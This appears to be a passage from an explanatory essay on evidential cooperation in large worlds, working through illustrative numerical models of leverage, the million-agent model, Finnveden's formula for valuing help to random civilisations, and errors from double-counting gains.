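The product shows whether a deal is possible, but not how much the agents gain. For every region of its own kind that joins the deal, an agent should expect half a region of the other kind to join. Its expected gain is therefore half the value that a region of the other kind would produce for it, minus the value that a region of its own kind gives up. Except in the two bargaining rows, the last column of the table gives this gain as a percentage of the value a region would otherwise have produced for its own agents.

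| Kind of help | Leverages | Product | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete swap, linear values, equal abilities | 1 and 1 | 1 | −50% |
| Half of each region, square-root returns | 2.4 and 2.4 | 5.8 | 6% |
| Sixfold cost advantage on one side | 6 and 1 | 6 | 10% and 20% |
| Sixfold cost advantage on both sides | 6 and 6 | 36 | 200% |
| Joint good worth 0.75 to each | 3 and 3 | 9 | 12.5% |
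| Bargaining, no loss to a third cooperator | 3 and 3 | 9 | 50% of the effort spent |
| Bargaining, with a loss to a third cooperator | 2 and 2 | 4 | none |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has estimated the leverages of real distant agents, and different assumptions would reorder the rows.

Under square-root returns, an agent that gives away half of its region loses 29 percent of the region's value and provides 71 percent to the recipient, a leverage of 2.4. When relative influence is one half, the best amount to give is 20 percent of the region, which has an expected gain of about 12 percent, compared with about 6 percent for giving half.

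When only one side has a production advantage, the agents have to agree on unequal contributions. For example, if the staplers use their whole regions for paperclips and the clippers use 40 percent of theirs for staples, the clippers gain 10 percent and the staplers 20 percent. When both sides have the advantage, each agent can switch its whole region to making what the other values. It gives up one region's worth of value and expects half of six regions' worth in return.

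### Why the product can mislead

Joint goods can at most double what two agents had, and a relative influence of one half lowers that limit to a gain of 50 percent. At that influence, a joint good worth 0.99 to each agent brings an expected gain of only 48.5 percent, even though its product is 9,801. Two sixfold cost advantages bring about four times that gain with a product of 36.

The bargaining rows use amounts from Finnveden's three-button game. Suppose a helper spends 1 unit to win a concession worth 3 to a distant agent. If nobody else loses, the helper's leverage is 3. If the concession takes 1 unit from a third cooperator, the cooperators as a group receive 2 units for each unit the helper spends.

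Suppose there are three equally common value systems, and each bargains equally often for the other two. For every unit that an agent's own kind spends, it should expect the other two kinds to spend 1 unit between them. Half of that wins the agent concessions worth 1.5 units, and the other half takes 0.5 units from it. The agent ends up with 1 unit, the same amount its own kind spent, so the 50 percent gain disappears. This happens even though no individual helper suffers the damage its own bargaining does.

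Even without such losses, bargaining may add little in total. The table gives the return per unit of effort, and a helper with few local parties to bargain with might find only a little bargaining worthwhile, whereas a cost advantage can apply to a whole region.

### Allowing for wrong guesses and different values

In every row, helpers are assumed to know what the recipients want. Suppose instead that each side chooses correctly with probability *p* and benefits nobody when it chooses wrongly. Each side's expected leverage is then multiplied by *p*, and the product of the two by *p*². With sixfold cost advantages on both sides, a deal remains possible if each side is right more than a third of the time. The threshold is two thirds for the joint good worth 0.75 to each side, and 83 percent for the half-and-half swap. In this example, a deal based on specialisation therefore remains possible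 with more mistakes, though specialisation probably also leads to more of them.

The comparison also depends on the values of the people who end up controlling resources. Forethought argues that very wealthy people with any linear preferences will spend mostly according to those, because they will quickly satisfy their other wants. It also expects people with diminishing returns to control few resources in the long run, because they would be less willing to trade secure holdings near Earth for larger, riskier ones farther away. People with linear preferences would therefore acquire most of the distant resources. If civilisations elsewhere develop in the same way, swaps between agents with square-root returns will contribute little, and most of the gains will have to come from cost differences and shared goods. This is a conjecture about people with technology that doesn't exist yet, and Forethought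 is very unsure what their preferences will be.

### The million-agent model

The table compares agents in groups of two or three. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) gives the full calculation for the million-agent model described earlier, in which each agent chooses between $1 for its own values and $3 for everyone's. An agent's influence is 0.002 over each of the 9,999 others who share its values and 0.001 over each of the remaining 990,000.

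If the agent defects, it should expect about 20 more of the like-minded agents to do the same. If it cooperates, it should expect about 1,010 other agents to cooperate because of its choice: 20 who share its values and 990 who don't. Each cooperator produces $3, of which 1 percent, or 3 cents, goes to the agent's own values.

| Source of the money | If the agent defects | If the agent cooperates |
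|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Others with the same values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with different values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Whether the agent should cooperate depends on how much cooperation multiplies the dollar. If cooperation multiplies it by *m* rather than 3, the agent expects about $10.11 × *m* from cooperating, because 1,011 cooperators, including itself, each put 1 percent of their output into its values. This exceeds the $21 it expects from defecting only if *m* is greater than about 2.08. If cooperation doubled the money, the agent would expect $20.22 and should defect.

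Cooperation has to more than double the value produced to be worthwhile, even though an agent that cooperates should expect about fifty times as many cooperators with other values as with its own. Their number doesn't make up for a smaller increase in value, because each cooperator spreads its output over everyone's values.

The model does not specify what produces the multiplier. Each region might make the good it is best at, or the agents might all make something they value a little. If the other agents also come in groups of 10,000, there are a hundred value systems, and the $3 could stand for a good that each system values 3 percent as much as its own favourite. Two groups alone could not make a deal over such a good, because each would give up 97 cents to give the other 3 cents. But the 99 other groups together receive $2.97 for those 97 cents, a leverage of about 3. Goods of this kind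 therefore fit the comparison in the table only if leverage includes the benefits to everyone.

### What the model leaves out

In a much larger universe with the same mix of agents, the break-even multiplier would fall slightly, from 2.08 to 1.98, because the dollar that the agent takes for itself would hardly matter.

In a world of a million agents, however, those with rare values do better by defecting. Someone whose values nobody else shares gets $1 by defecting. If they cooperate, they should expect about a thousand others to cooperate, but each will spend only three millionths of a dollar on that person's values, or about a third of a cent in total. At a multiplier of 3, cooperation is worthwhile for an agent only if roughly 1,000 agents, including itself, share its values.

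Chi and Aldred acknowledge that their model handles such minorities badly. Agents in a small group have good reason to defect whatever the others do. Their situation therefore differs from that of larger groups, and their choices should be less correlated with everyone else's. But in the model, they are still more likely to cooperate if another agent does.

At the other extreme, an agent may have reason to cooperate without any acausal influence. If more than a third of all agents share its values, dividing $3 equally directly gives agents with those values more than $1 in total, so even a causal decision theorist should cooperate. Some shared projects work this way, but the gain is not a benefit of acausal cooperation.

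Chi and Aldred also warn that models differ on whether having more agents with one's own values favours cooperation. It does in their model, where the required multiplier would fall to 1.33 if half of all agents in a very large world shared an agent's values, because half of every cooperator's output would go to those values. In Treutlein's models with two types, agents who believe their type is common expect to make most of the concessions and receive few in return. Neither result holds for every kind of help. The equal shares in Chi and Aldred's model suit a good that everyone values, while Treutlein's models suit agents who each devote part of a region to someone else's separate goals.

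### Helping a random civilisation

Both calculations so far treat other agents' values as either identical to one's own or irrelevant to them. Finnveden allows for partial overlap in his model of how much accepting ECL should increase the value an agent places on helping a randomly chosen civilisation.

Let *v* be the overlap between an agent's universe-wide values and those of some distant civilisation. If *v* is 1, the agent cares as much about a benefit to that civilisation's values as about a benefit to its own. If *v* is 0.5, it cares half as much, and if *v* is 0, not at all. Let *f* be the average of *v* across civilisations.

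The agent can benefit a random civilisation's values by 1 unit or its own by *x* units. Without ECL, helping the random civilisation is worth *f* units to the agent, so it should help only if *x* is less than *f*, which means the help has a leverage of more than 1/*f*.

With ECL, the agent must also consider its choice as evidence about other civilisations, which Finnveden assumes face an equivalent choice. If the agent benefits itself, others are more likely to benefit themselves by *x*, and the agent values each such benefit at *v* × *x*. If it helps a random civilisation, others are more likely to help random civilisations, and the agent values each such act at *f*.

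Let *C* be the agent's influence added up over all civilisations, and let *S* be the same sum after multiplying the influence over each civilisation by its value overlap. Benefiting itself is then worth *x* × *S*, and helping at random is worth *f* × *C*. The agent should help if

*x* < *f* × *C* / *S*.

Accepting ECL therefore multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by *C* / *S*. Influence over civilisations that share none of the agent's values adds to *C* but not to *S*, so it raises this factor. If *r* is the agent's average influence over values it doesn't share, divided by its average influence over values it does share, the factor becomes

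1 + *r* × (1 − *f*) / *f*.

Finnveden bases his estimate of *f* on his uncertainty about his own values. He gives a one in three chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism. In that case, he guesses that a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share them. Otherwise his values will be complex, and he would care about benefits to other civilisations about 10 percent as much as benefits to his own. The weighted average is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 18 percent. He uses one third for relative influence, though he says he feels "pretty clueless" about it.

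With these inputs, the factor is about 2.5. Helping a random civilisation is worthwhile only if the leverage exceeds 5.6 without ECL, or 2.2 with it. Accepting ECL therefore changes what the agent should do only when leverage is between 2.2 and 5.6.

### How much the guesses matter

Finnveden calls his inputs wild guesses, and his range of 1.5 to 10, mentioned earlier, allows for other values. The table applies his formula to several combinations of inputs.

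| Average value overlap | Relative influence | Factor from ECL | Leverage needed without ECL | Leverage needed with ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 18% | 1/10 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 18% | 1/3 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 18% | 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 2% | 1/3 | 17 | 50 | 2.9 |

A large proportional increase in concern for others doesn't mean that an agent should do a lot for them, since the agent may have cared very little to begin with. Someone whose values overlap with others' by only 2 percent should care 17 times as much about a random civilisation after accepting ECL, but still less than someone with an overlap of 18 percent, whose concern rises only 2.5 times.

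The factor also cannot reach 10 at Finnveden's own estimate of value overlap, because even a relative influence of 1 would give only 5.6. If relative influence is one third, value overlap must fall to about 3.6 percent for the factor to reach 10. The upper end of his range therefore requires either a much lower overlap than he guessed, or a lower overlap combined with influence that depends less on shared values.

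The formula also applies to the million-agent model, where overlap is complete with 1 percent of agents and zero with the rest, so *f* is 0.01. With relative influence at one half, the required leverage is 1.98, the same as the multiplier for a very large world. The two models use different scenarios and numbers, but both weigh influence over like-minded agents against influence over other agents in the same way, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

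In a draft of his work on the implications of ECL, Finnveden gives an argument for a relative influence close to 1: the case for helping other value systems is much the same whatever one's own values are, so one person's response to it should be similar evidence about everyone's. His counterargument is that people already know something about how others respond to such arguments from watching them. The new evidence in any one decision may then mostly concern agents who are especially similar, and shared values may be part of that similarity. A reader of his estimate objected that one of the two discussions Finnveden cites on the question supports influence over agents who aren't exact copies, but such agents might still share one's values.

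Finnveden leaves out two groups of civilisations. Those with purely local values have no reason to practise ECL, so he expects no influence over them. He also assumes at first that misaligned AI systems make decisions too differently from humans to be correlated with them. He thinks including these systems would change little, at most doubling the value of helping at random, because he doesn't expect them to control significantly more civilisations than evolved species do and he finds the case for cooperating with them weaker.

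Finnveden's assumption that other civilisations face an equivalent choice may matter more. It holds only if they value broad help about as much as humans do and have opportunities to help that are about as good. He calls the assumption "a bit shaky" but good enough for a first attempt.

### Why the gains do not add up

Adding the separate gains from each kind of help usually gives too high a total, because an agent can't use the same resources for every kind at once.

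Suppose again that there are two equally common kinds of agent and that relative influence is one half. Each region has 100 units of resources, and each unit spent on the region's own agents produces 1 unit of value for them. A region can also help the other kind in any of three ways. It can solve an urgent problem, which produces 20 units of value per unit of resources but needs only 10 units of resources. It can make a specialised good, which produces 6 units of value per unit of resources. It can also make a joint good, which produces 0.75 units of value for each side per unit of resources.

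| Use of resources | Most units it can use | Expected gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent problem | 10 | 90 |
| Specialised good | 100 | 200 |
| Joint good | 100 | 12.5 |

The gains add up to 302.5, but achieving all of them would take 210 units, and the region has only 100. The best plan is to spend 10 units on the urgent problem and 90 on the specialised good, which gives an expected gain of 90 + 180 = 270. This plan leaves nothing for the joint good. If neither region could make the specialised good, spending the remaining 90 units on the joint good would add 11.25.

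The more the options compete for resources, the more simple addition overstates their total value. Solving the urgent problem takes so few resources that it hardly affects anything else. The specialised and joint goods could each use the whole region, so choosing one means giving up the other.

Diminishing returns and cost advantages can also interact within a single exchange. If agents have square-root returns and sixfold cost advantages on both sides, each should give 60 percent of its region and expects to gain about 58 percent. That is more than the 12 percent available from diminishing returns alone, but far less than the 200 percent that agents with linear values would gain from the same cost advantages, because six times as many units are worth only about 2.4 times as much to an agent with square-root returns.

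Help can also have diminishing returns for the recipient. With square-root returns, a tenth of a region produces 32 percent of the whole region's potential value, and a second tenth raises this to 45 percent. Valuing each tenth separately and adding the results would give 63 percent.

Finnveden's factor also makes it possible to count a gain twice. With his inputs, an act that gives a random civilisation 3 units for every unit the helper gives up is worth 0.53 times as much as the alternative if ECL is ignored, and about 1.36 times as much if ECL is included. That increase is the value of the help that others become more likely to provide. The helper can't add this value again as a separate benefit, whether the help comes through specialisation, joint goods or some other means.

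### When value only changes hands

Competition over a fixed resource produces a similar error, because one cooperator may gain what another would otherwise have had. The correction can be large in the case of space settlement. Finnveden cites his earlier estimate that if humanity died out, aliens would eventually settle about two thirds of the space that humanity could have reached before them.

Suppose we consider only human extinction and give aliens' values the weight implied by Finnveden's inputs. Without ECL, a human would value alien use of the space humans would have used at 18 percent of human use. Aliens would then recover about 12 percent of the value lost, leaving a loss of 88 percent. With ECL, the weight rises to 45 percent, so aliens would recover about 30 percent, leaving a loss of 70 percent.

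Making random civilisations 2.5 times as important therefore reduces the value of preventing extinction by only about a fifth. If humans and aliens counted equally, extinction would still lose a third of the total value, because a third of the space would stay empty. The cooperators as a group gain only this third when humanity survives. Aliens would have used the other two thirds anyway, so counting human and alien settlement as separate gains would count the same space twice.
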